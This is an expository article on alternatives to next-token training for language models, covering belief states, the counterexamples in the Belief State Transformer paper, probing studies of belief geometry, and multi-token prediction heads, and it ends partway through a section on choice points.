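# Multi-token and belief-state training objectives as alternatives to next-token prediction

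## Next-token training, hidden states and belief states

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all large language models learn by next-token prediction, in which the model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually follows. Claude Shannon studied the prediction of text symbol by symbol as early as 1948. Some newer training objectives have the model predict several upcoming pieces, while others train its internal state to predict the next internal state or a summary of the text still to come. Researchers proposed most of these objectives because they suspected that a model can predict the next piece well and still store too little about what comes later.

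### From text to a loss

Tokens are pieces of text (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes) from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained some models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and others directly on bytes. We write a text of $T$ tokens as $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$.

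A transformer, the network design behind most of these models, turns every token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes a weighted mixture, at every position, of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, but no later ones. The weights depend on what the vectors contain, so the computation at a pronoun can draw mostly on a name hundreds of tokens back. The stack of layers is called the trunk, and its output vector at position $t$ is the hidden state, $h_t$. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses "hidden state" only for this final output and "latent state" for vectors anywhere in the network; other researchers use "latent" or "representation" for both.

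The output head turns $h_t$ into a prediction of $x_{t+1}$. In the standard design, it multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The head has no other input, so any information from $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ that the model uses to predict $x_{t+1}$ has to pass through $h_t$.

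Training also needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With natural logarithms a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 about 4.6. Summed over a text, this gives the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

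Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters. Instead of the average loss, researchers often report its exponential, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The optimiser computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The error signal from position $t$ flows back through $h_t$ into the trunk and, through attention, into the vectors at earlier positions.

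Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens. To learn the fourth word of a sentence, for example, it receives the actual first three, even if it would have guessed the second wrong. Teacher forcing lets the network compute the loss at every position in one parallel pass, because the full training text is already available.

When a trained model generates text, it has no true text to condition on at each new step. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the procedure: the model samples a token from its predicted distribution, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the input and repeats. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that training and generation should be treated separately because they fail in different ways. If a model errs with probability 0.01 at each step,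 the chance of at least one error in 200 generated tokens exceeds 0.86. That calculation concerns generation and assumes that training has already produced a predictor with an error rate of only 0.01. Whether teacher forcing produces such a predictor on a given task is a separate question, and the one that a change of training objective could affect.

### What the chain rule guarantees

Predicting one token at a time sounds narrow. In principle it is not, because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of the text "the cat sat" equals the probability that a text begins with "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". In general:

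$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Every factor on the right-hand side is a next-token probability. A model that gets them all exactly right defines the correct distribution over whole texts, and sampling from it token by token produces each text with the correct frequency. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that this holds for any distribution over sequences. For example, if the texts are mazes followed by their solutions, a perfect next-token predictor solves mazes.

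The guarantee concerns what a next-token predictor can represent. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) gives two reasons why a trained model may fall short of it: the network may lack the capacity, or gradient-based training may fail to find a good solution that exists. The chain rule also does not specify how the network computes each factor. The factor for token 50 depends on all 49 tokens before it, and the network may compute it from scratch at that point. The chain rule does not require the hidden state at position 20 to contain anything useful for predicting token 50.

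### One vector or the whole past

A letter opens with "Dear Maria" and addresses Maria by name again three pages later, in its closing line. Halfway down the second page, the name doesn't affect the next word, but it does affect how the letter will end. Must a model's hidden state at that point contain the name?

A recurrent network, an older design, reads a text token by token and carries forward a single state of fixed size. That state must hold everything from the text that the network will need later, because anything left out is lost. A transformer keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so when it reaches the closing line, attention can fetch the name from the vectors computed at the word "Maria". Teoh and colleagues describe this as a memory that grows with the length of the text, combined with ad hoc lookups, and conclude that a transformer has no built-in incentive to compress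 the past into one vector.

In a standard transformer, later positions attend to vectors inside the trunk at each layer, but never to the top layer's output, $h_t$. Only the output head uses $h_t$, so $h_t$ only has to determine the distribution of $x_{t+1}$.

The issue behind the newer objectives is whether the hidden state at one position should hold everything the text so far reveals about the future, or whether the model may leave some of that information at earlier positions and retrieve it later by attention. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that a model can predict the next token perfectly with an incomplete hidden state, so ordinary training does not settle the issue. Teoh and colleagues think the answer matters for generalisation because, on their account, a transformer under no pressure to compress often learns complicated shortcuts that fit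 the training data and fail elsewhere. However, attention can recover a name exactly from its earlier position, and copying it into every later hidden state would take up room that the model might use better.

### Belief states

A hidden state that does hold everything about the future is a belief state. Hu and colleagues define it by sampling. A vector $v$ is a belief state for the prefix $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ if there is a randomised function $g$, that is, a function that may use random numbers, such that $g(v)$ produces continuations with the distribution

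$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

The same $g$ must work for every prefix. If each prefix could have its own $g$, that function could ignore the vector and always output the correct distribution for its prefix, so any vector would satisfy the condition.

Teoh and colleagues use the language of statistics. For them a belief state $b_t$ is a quantity computed from the history that satisfies, for every bounded measurable function $f$ of the future tokens,

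$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1}, \ldots, X_T) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1}, \ldots, X_T) \mid X_1, \ldots, X_t]$$

with exceptions of total probability zero at most. In words: anything that one might want to forecast about the rest of the text, one can forecast as well from $b_t$ as from the entire history. To see that this matches the sampling definition, let $f$ equal 1 if the text continues with some particular string and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $f$ is then the probability of that string. If the equation holds for every such $f$, then $b_t$ and the history give each possible continuation the same probability, which is exactly what a sampler needs.

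Statisticians call a quantity with this property a sufficient statistic. The idea comes from control theory, where a controller has to act on a system it can only partly observe. Teoh and colleagues trace it to Charlotte Striebel's paper *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965). *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits 1965 work by Åström for the form in which the state lists a probability for each possible condition of the world.

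*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the idea into artificial intelligence and illustrated it with a small example. An agent moves along a row of four cells, the third of which is its goal. It can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If a wall blocks the agent, it stays where it is. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells, each equally likely, then moves east and does not see the goal. Before that observation is taken into account, the first cell has a probability of 0.067, because the agent can be there only if the move failed, and the second and fourth cells have 0.3 each. The remaining third of the probability was on the goal, which the observation rules out. Rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45 and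 0.45 for the first, second and fourth cells. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736.

Those three numbers replace the agent's whole record of moves and observations, because the record contains no further information about where the agent is. The agent can update them using only the old numbers, its latest move and its latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues also explain that the most probable cell alone would not be an adequate state, because it omits how uncertain the agent is, and a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark than to keep going.

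Text usually has no agreed list of world conditions to assign probabilities to, so the definitions for language models refer directly to future tokens. Hu and colleagues treat the two forms of definition as expressing the same idea. The definitions for language models require that some function can recover the future from the vector. That function may be arbitrarily complicated, so a hidden state can be a belief state even if a simple read-out finds little in it. The definitions also refer to the true distribution of texts, which researchers can write down for an artificial task but not for English, so they can test the property only indirectly in English.

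### Sufficient and minimal, marginal and joint

A state is sufficient if it contains everything from the history that helps predict the future. It is minimal if it also contains nothing else, so that any two histories with the same distribution of futures have the same state. A toy language from Ahn and colleagues shows the difference. Each text has seven bits, and the first four are independent fair coin tosses. The last three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1, and flip each of them if the fourth is 0.

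Suppose the first four bits have appeared. The histories 0111 and 1000 both lead to the ending 011, the first by repetition and the second by flipping. The sixteen possible histories pair off in this way, leaving eight possible endings. A state that stores all four bits is sufficient, as the full history always is, but it is not minimal, because it distinguishes histories that lead to the same ending. The three bits of the coming ending are both sufficient and minimal. The first three bits of the text are not sufficient, because the fourth determines whether they are repeated or flipped. At this position, the output head needs only the fifth bit.

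Neither definition requires a belief state to be minimal. A vector containing a verbatim copy of the text would qualify, and so would a transformer's vectors at all positions taken together. When researchers call a belief state compact, they mainly mean that it fits into one vector of fixed size, which is a weaker claim than saying it contains no unnecessary information.

The same toy language shows the difference between two ways of predicting several tokens. The marginal probability of a future token is its probability taken alone, $P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. The joint probability covers the future tokens together, $P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. One position earlier in the example, the text so far is 011. Each of the four remaining bits has a marginal probability of 1/2 of being 0 or 1, and the same would be true after any other three bits. A model that predicts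 only marginals can therefore discard all three bits without losing accuracy. But only two continuations are possible, 1011 and 0100, each with probability 1/2, whereas multiplying the four marginals would give all sixteen four-bit strings equal probability. To predict the joint distribution correctly, the model needs all three bits in its hidden state. A belief state is the extreme case, with enough information to determine the joint distribution over the entire rest of the text.

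### The objectives

Alternatives to next-token training differ in what else the model predicts and in what extra information it receives while predicting. Gloeckle and colleagues train separate heads for several future tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a chain of extra modules to predict future tokens, as *LightMTP* (2026) describes. Ahn and colleagues propose a lighter module for joint prediction. Hu and colleagues work from both ends of a text, and Teoh and colleagues predict hidden states. Mahajan and colleagues propose future summary prediction, in which the model predicts a condensed version of the continuation. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists two forms of this summary: a bag of words, which records the coming words without their order, and features from a second model that reads texts in reverse.

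An objective's horizon is the number of tokens it covers beyond the next one. Papers differ in whether they include the next token in their counts. Gloeckle and colleagues do, so their "4-token prediction" has a horizon of three.

| Objective | What the model learns to predict at each position | What the prediction may use besides the hidden state there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | The next token | Nothing |
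| Separate future tokens | The next token and several later ones, each by its marginal probability | Nothing |
| Several tokens jointly | The next token and several later ones, by their joint probability | The true tokens in between; in DeepSeek-V3's version also the vectors at earlier positions |
| Tokens from both directions (Belief State Transformer) | The token after a prefix and the token before a suffix | A vector that encodes the suffix |
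| Next hidden state (next-latent prediction) | The next token and the next hidden state | For the hidden state, the true next token |
| Summary of the future | The next token and a condensed form of the continuation | Nothing |

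## Why accurate next-token prediction need not store the future in one state

The case for supplementing next-token prediction starts from three premises. In a transformer, only the output head uses the hidden state $h_t$, and later positions attend to vectors from lower in the trunk. Two texts can also have the same next-token probabilities but continue differently further on.

If two texts have the same next-token probabilities but different distributions over longer continuations, a model can give both the same hidden state $h_t$ without raising the loss. The loss at position $t$ is unaffected because the output head needs the same probabilities for both texts. The loss at later positions is unaffected because those positions get the information they need from lower-layer vectors. The loss can therefore reach its minimum even when $h_t$ is the same for both texts and so is not a belief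 state.

The argument breaks down for a recurrent network, whose state is all it carries forward.

### Theorem 3 and its counterexample

Hu and colleagues state the conclusion as Theorem 3 of their paper. They consider an encoder $F$, which maps a prefix to a vector, and an output head $\mathsf{T}$, which together predict the next token perfectly:

$$\mathsf{T}(F(x_1, \ldots, x_t)) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

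The theorem states that, for some distribution over texts, a predictor can satisfy this equation even though the vector its output head receives is not a belief state. In a footnote, the paper describes the underlying fact as well known and says the theorem formalises it for contrast with the paper's own model.

The proof is a single example. Only two texts exist, ACA and BCB, each with probability 1/2, and the encoder outputs two numbers.

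| Text so far | Vector from $F$ | Prediction from $\mathsf{T}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, 1/2 each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

This predictor has a loss of one bit (0.69 nats) on the first token, which is equally likely to be A or B, and zero on the other two. No predictor can do better. But it gives the prefixes A and B the same vector, although A continues with CA and B with CB. Any function $g$ applied to that vector produces the same distribution of continuations for both prefixes, so the vector is not a belief state.

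The proof works because $F$ takes the whole prefix as input each time. The vector for AC doesn't have to be computed from the vector for A, so the encoder can give different vectors to two texts that had the same vector one step earlier.

Hu and colleagues prove that some optimal predictor, for some distribution, lacks a belief state in its last vector. This claim is fairly weak, because an encoder that gives A and B different vectors is equally optimal for the same two texts, and its vectors are belief states. The proof gives no evidence about which of the two encoders gradient descent would find. The model as a whole also hasn't lost any information, since the first token is still in the input and in the vectors computed from it.

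### An example with two bits

A slightly longer example gives more interesting probabilities. It does not come from the paper, but it closely resembles one that Hu and colleagues use for a related theorem, in which the opening token determines whether the next symbol appears twice.

Each text has four tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is always a neutral token, N. The last two are bits, which are equal if the first token is A and different if it is B. The possible texts are AN00, AN11, BN01 and BN10, each with probability 1/4.

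| Text so far | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Next two bits: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AN | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BN | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AN or BN, not recorded which | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After N, each of the next two bits, considered on its own, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether the text began with A or B. Only the joint distribution of the two bits depends on the opening token. The hidden state at N, $h_2$, can therefore be the same vector in both cases without reducing next-token accuracy. In that case, $h_2$ fits the bottom row of the table, and a sampler using $h_2$ alone would produce impossible texts half the time.

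The opening token matters one position later. If the first bit was 0, the second bit is always 0 after A and always 1 after B. A transformer can predict the second bit correctly without passing any information through $h_2$, by attending from the position of the first bit to the position of the opening token, retrieving A or B, and combining it with the first bit.

The transformer's loss is then 0.69 for the opening token, 0 for N, 0.69 for the first bit and 0 for the second. The total, 1.39, is the minimum. A recurrent network with the same merged state at N would have to guess the second bit, which would raise its loss to 2.08. Minimizing the loss therefore requires the recurrent network, but not the transformer, to keep A or B in its state at N.

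### Belief states in transformers trained only on next tokens

Trained transformers often contain more than the theorem requires of them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on next-token prediction alone and then looked for belief states inside them. Their texts came from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a list of probabilities over the hidden states, just as the agent in the row of four cells does. If $\eta$ is that list, written as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state while emitting token $x$, then the list after seeing $x$ is

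$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The transformers had four layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. For every possible input, Shai and colleagues computed the exact belief state and recorded the residual stream, which is the vector at each position that every layer adds its output to. They then fitted a linear map from these vectors to the belief states.

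One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal in a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the final layer reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When Shai and colleagues fitted the projection on 20 per cent of the inputs, it also reproduced the fractal on the rest. The fractal collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

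This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because Mess3 leaves no room for the gap. The transition matrices in the paper imply that each hidden state emits its favoured token with probability 0.7725 and each of the others with probability 0.11375. If $b_i$ is the belief in state $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that its favoured token comes next, then

$$p_i = 0.11375 + 0.65875\, b_i.$$

On Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a perfect next-token predictor must encode that state in its last vector. The linear form of the encoding is still an empirical finding.

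The other process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), is a real test because many of its 36 distinct belief states share their next-token probabilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The second bit of each triple is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit helps determine the third. This is the same situation as at N in the two-bit example.

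Here Shai and colleagues found the belief states when they joined the vectors of all layers at a position into one long vector, but not in the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network had learned distinctions that were useless for predicting the next token, and the final layer had lost at least some of them. The gap that the theorem permits therefore occurred in this one small trained model. Hu and colleagues describe the finding as a non-compact belief state.

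Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 proof that a recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must hold everything relevant to the future in its state. For transformers, they only hypothesize that this information must be present across the layers at each position. The two-bit example suggests that even this is not logically necessary, since a transformer can solve it without recording A or B in any layer at N. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states, so the representations they found reflect a tendency of gradient training rather than a requirement of accurate prediction.

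Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, summarise the 2024 result more strongly, as showing that transformers minimising next-token loss must represent the distribution of the entire future. They also explain how a transformer builds a belief without a recurrent update. In a one-layer model trained on Mess3, attention starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. The sum forms a fractal that differs from the true belief geometry, and the feed-forward network then transforms it into something close to that geometry. A transformer can thus have a good belief state at every position while computing each one afresh from the tokens, without updating the previous one.

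### Several hidden factors, large models and ordinary-looking text

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into one token stream. Tracking the joint belief would take 242 dimensions, while tracking a separate belief for each process takes 10, and the trained networks ended up using about 10. However, each separate belief in these processes corresponds one-to-one to the next-token probabilities of its process, so the experiment shows how transformers arrange beliefs but does not test whether they keep distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

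The test on large language models is more relevant. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes fitted to single layers recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. To check whether the probes were only recovering next-token probabilities, Balcells and colleagues measured how well the true probabilities, or their logarithms, predicted the beliefs. For two families of processes, Wing and Strata, the models' vectors predicted the beliefs better than either. For a third, Arch, the result depended on the parameters. For Mess3, the test can't distinguish beliefs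 from next-token probabilities, for the reason given above.

The high $R^2$ values should be discounted somewhat because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally. For most families, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences where each letter depended on at most the letter before it, so part of the score comes from something other than long-range belief tracking. However, the differences between processes followed the theory, which is harder to attribute to either factor.

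Balcells and colleagues also edited the vectors, replacing the belief at the last ten positions with a different one in the last third of the layers. The model's next-token prediction shifted towards the one that the new belief implied. Since a belief contains the next-token probabilities, this alone doesn't show that the model uses the rest of the belief. They leave open whether the additional information affects any prediction beyond the next token. That question matters here because a probe can detect a distinction that the model never uses.

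In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to real language, written by a teacher model while its internal vectors were nudged in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A model with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, carried some information about the active direction. Its best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A probe identified the direction in 57.7 per cent of cases, against 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer, which had access to the teacher's probabilities. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped anywhere instead of to a neighbour, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the signal therefore comes from recognising the current direction,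 and only a little from having learned how it moves. The active direction also changes the next token's probabilities, so next-token training rewards tracking it directly.

### Reading upcoming tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single vector from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, as it processed ordinary text, and tried to read from it what the model would predict several tokens later. Their best method copied the vector into a second run of the same model, after a short artificial prompt optimised to extract this information. The second run also received the tokens the original run had produced in between.

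At a horizon of one, this recovered GPT-J's own prediction in more than 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline using counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy was highest for vectors from the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. This fits the RRXOR result, where information about later tokens was present in the trunk but faded before the output head.

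The result falls short of showing that language models plan, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. Accuracy was 26 per cent where the model's confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. A complete belief state about GPT-J's own predictions, together with the tokens in between, would in principle have allowed 100 per cent accuracy. The vector may lack some of the necessary information, or the method of reading it may fail to recover that information.

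*Future Lens* also left open why the information was there. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the prediction there but useful later. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that are best for predicting the next token also happen to help later. To separate them, the study used myopic training, which prevents the error signal from later predictions from reaching computations at earlier positions. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the type of text. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths in graphs carried more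 about tokens further ahead.

### What an objective permits and what training produces

Next-token prediction permits a model to drop A or B at N. Whether gradient descent does so is a separate matter, and Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how it can fail to. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor does without it, which is the same standard of optimality as in Theorem 3. Then they divide the error signal that shapes a vector at a given position and layer into three parts:

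- direct learning, from the prediction of the next token at that position;
- pre-caching, from later predictions that reach the vector through attention;
- circuit sharing, from predictions that don't involve the vector at all but change the parameters that compute it, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

Pre-caching can't affect $h_t$, because no later position reads it, but circuit sharing can. In the two-bit example, the model needs an attention head that fetches the opening token when it reads the first bit. The same head also operates at N, where it may fetch A or B unnecessarily. Later layers may or may not remove this information before the output head. A trained model could therefore have a belief state at N even though its training objective does not require one.

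Transformers sometimes need pre-caching in their lower layers. Rofin and colleagues built a task in which the model reads random tokens and must then produce the ones that most often followed the token "A". Each position has to record whether the token before it was "A", which doesn't help predict the next random token. Models trained myopically never learned the task. Attention can use only what earlier positions have computed, so a transformer that doesn't store the future in $h_t$ may still have to compute information for later predictions in the layers below.

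They also trained a transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, where some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes read these irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones. Summed over training, the combined influence of the three signals was between 4.42 and 10.07 for the irrelevant squares and between 12.14 and 19.05 for the relevant ones (95 per cent confidence intervals). For the irrelevant squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, and nearly all the influence came from circuit sharing, with a small contribution from pre-caching. The model therefore learned about the irrelevant squares as a by-product. Other tasks may not produce this by-product at all. On the path-star task, for example, ordinary next-token training fails to find the route.

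## Separate heads for several future tokens

The most direct alternative to next-token training is to train the model to predict later tokens as well as the next one. Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta gave a transformer one output head for each future token and trained all the heads together. Each head predicts its token independently of the others, which limits what the hidden state must encode to meet the objective.

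### From one trunk to several predictions

The trunk reads the text as before and produces the vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_t$. Above it sit $n$ heads. Head $i$ predicts the token $i$ places ahead, so head 1 is the ordinary next-token head. The last head predicts $n$ places ahead, but the horizon is $n-1$, because it counts only the tokens beyond the next one. Each head is a single transformer layer, $f_i$, with its own parameters. All heads share one unembedding matrix, $U$, which produces the vocabulary scores:

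$$P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(U f_i(h_1, \ldots, h_t)\big)$$

The loss adds up the cross-entropy losses of all heads at all positions, with equal weight:

$$L_n(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid h_1, \ldots, h_t)$$

With $n = 1$, this is the next-token loss. After training, the model can generate text with only the first head, as an ordinary next-token predictor, or use the other heads to draft tokens and speed up generation.

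A head that is a transformer layer includes attention, so at position $t$ it can use the trunk's outputs at earlier positions as well as $h_t$. If predicting a future token requires the name "Maria" from the top of a letter, the head can get it from those earlier outputs. Training therefore pressures the trunk to hold information about the future in its outputs as a whole, not in $h_t$ alone.

Gloeckle and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal across models by removing one trunk layer for every head they added. Their 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so in its 4-token version the next-token prediction passes through only 29. Any benefit from the extra heads has to outweigh that loss of depth.

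Extra heads also threaten to use a lot of memory. For each position, a head produces $V$ scores, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and training needs a gradient for every score. In the 7-billion-parameter model $V$ is 32,000, while a hidden state has only $d = 4{,}096$ numbers. If the program holds the scores of all heads at once, peak memory grows as $O(nV + d)$. Gloeckle and colleagues reordered the computation:

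1. Run the trunk forward once and keep its outputs.
2. Run one head forward, compute its loss, and run backward through that head as far as the trunk's output.
3. Keep the resulting gradient, which has $d$ numbers per position, and delete the head's scores.
4. Do the same for each remaining head, adding its gradient to the stored one.
5. Run backward through the trunk once, using the sum.

Only one head's scores exist at any time, so peak memory falls to $O(V + d)$. The final gradient is unchanged, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Gloeckle and colleagues say that this adds no running time, but they measured training as 2 to 7 per cent slower with two heads and 7 to 22 per cent slower with four. They attribute the slowdown to a fixable inefficiency in how their code spread the work over several processors.

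### Two forerunners

In *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) had already attached several heads to one transformer to speed up translation and image generation. They lacked the memory to train all heads at once, so for each batch they used the loss from only one randomly chosen head.

They started from a trained translation model, froze it, and trained only the new parts. With six heads, this produced an average of 1.76 tokens per step that the model itself would have produced. When they trained the whole model, the average rose to 2.98, but the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations) fell from 26.08 to 24.69. The heads could apparently extract little about later tokens from the frozen model's hidden states, and changing those states to help the heads made the next-token predictions worse.

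In *ProphetNet*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a model to predict several future tokens. Its encoder reads a source text and its decoder writes a target text. According to *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020), the decoder has additional self-attention streams, each of which predicts one future token from the main stream's hidden states. Gloeckle and colleagues object that this design replicates the trunk's vectors once per future token, whereas their own design allows comparisons at equal compute.

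### Where the loss treats future tokens as independent

Gloeckle and colleagues start from the joint probability of the next $n$ tokens and then replace it with a product of separate ones:

$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+n} \mid h_1, \ldots, h_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_{t+i} \mid h_1, \ldots, h_t)$$

The two sides are equal only if the future tokens are independent of one another given the trunk's output, and in ordinary text they are not. After "She moved to", the next two words might be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the two cities are equally likely, head 1 splits its probability evenly between "New" and "Los", and head 2 splits its own evenly between "York" and "Angeles". The product then gives "New Angeles" as much probability as either real city, even though each head has the correct marginal distribution.

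The same thing happens in the two-bit example, where the texts AN00, AN11, BN01 and BN10 are equally likely. At N, each bit taken separately is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether the text began with A or B. Heads 1 and 2 therefore reach their minimum combined loss of 1.39 by assigning probability 1/2 to each value, even if the trunk produces the same vector for AN and BN. More heads would not help. At the opening letter, three heads would predict N and the two bits, and the correct probabilities would again be the same for A and B. A prediction depends on the letter only after the first bit has appeared, and attention can then retrieve the letter.

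Gloeckle and colleagues also tried a "causal" variant, in which each head takes the previous head's output as input. The problem remains because the later head receives a vector instead of the token that actually came next, so it still predicts from $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ alone.

### Theorem 4

Hu and colleagues prove the general point as Theorem 4. They consider an encoder $F$ and $H$ heads, each of which predicts its token perfectly from the same vector:

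$$\mathsf{T}_j(F(x_1, \ldots, x_t)) = P(x_{t+j} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \ldots, H$$

The theorem states that, for some distribution over texts, a model can satisfy all these equations even though the vector is not a belief state. The proof uses four equally likely texts, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two symbols match if the text starts with D and differ if it starts with S.

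| Text so far | Vector from $F$ | Next token | Token after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | D or S, 1/2 each | A or B, 1/2 each |
| D or S | (−1, 1) | A or B, 1/2 each | A or B, 1/2 each |
| DA or SB | (1, −1) | A | (text has ended) |
| DB or SA | (1, 1) | B | (text has ended) |

DA and SB can safely share a vector because both are followed by A. D and S cannot safely share one, because a sampler given only (−1, 1) cannot determine whether to repeat the next symbol or change it, even though every head has the lowest possible loss.

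However, extra heads do require more of the model than next-token training does. With the texts ACA and BCB from Theorem 3, one extra head forces the model to give the prefixes A and B different vectors, since that head must predict a final A after the first prefix and a final B after the second. If the texts were ACCA and BCCB, it would take two extra heads to force this difference. More generally, if the text so far fully determines the remaining tokens and the heads predict all of them correctly, the vector the heads take as input must be a belief state, because it is enough to produce the whole continuation.

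Separate heads thus capture nothing beyond the last token they predict, and up to that point they miss any difference that appears only in the tokens' joint distribution. Adding heads extends the range but does not fix the second problem. The requirement on $h_t$ is weaker in Meta's design than in the theorem, because the heads can also use the earlier vectors.

### Choice points

Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that extra heads help because teacher forcing otherwise lets a model concentrate on very short-term patterns. A head that predicts three tokens ahead must do so without seeing the two tokens in between, which is closer to the situation during generation. The input still comes from the training text, though, so the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

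Their more specific argument is about choice points, tokens that constrain much of what follows, such as the final answer to a question. A choice between synonyms, by contrast, may have no further consequences. Consider the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, in which only the step from 5 to A is hard to predict. Once A has appeared, B and C are easy, but before it has appeared they are as hard as A itself. With three heads, the hard predictions are:

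- from 3, the token A;
- from 4, the tokens A and B;
- from 5, the tokens A, B and C.

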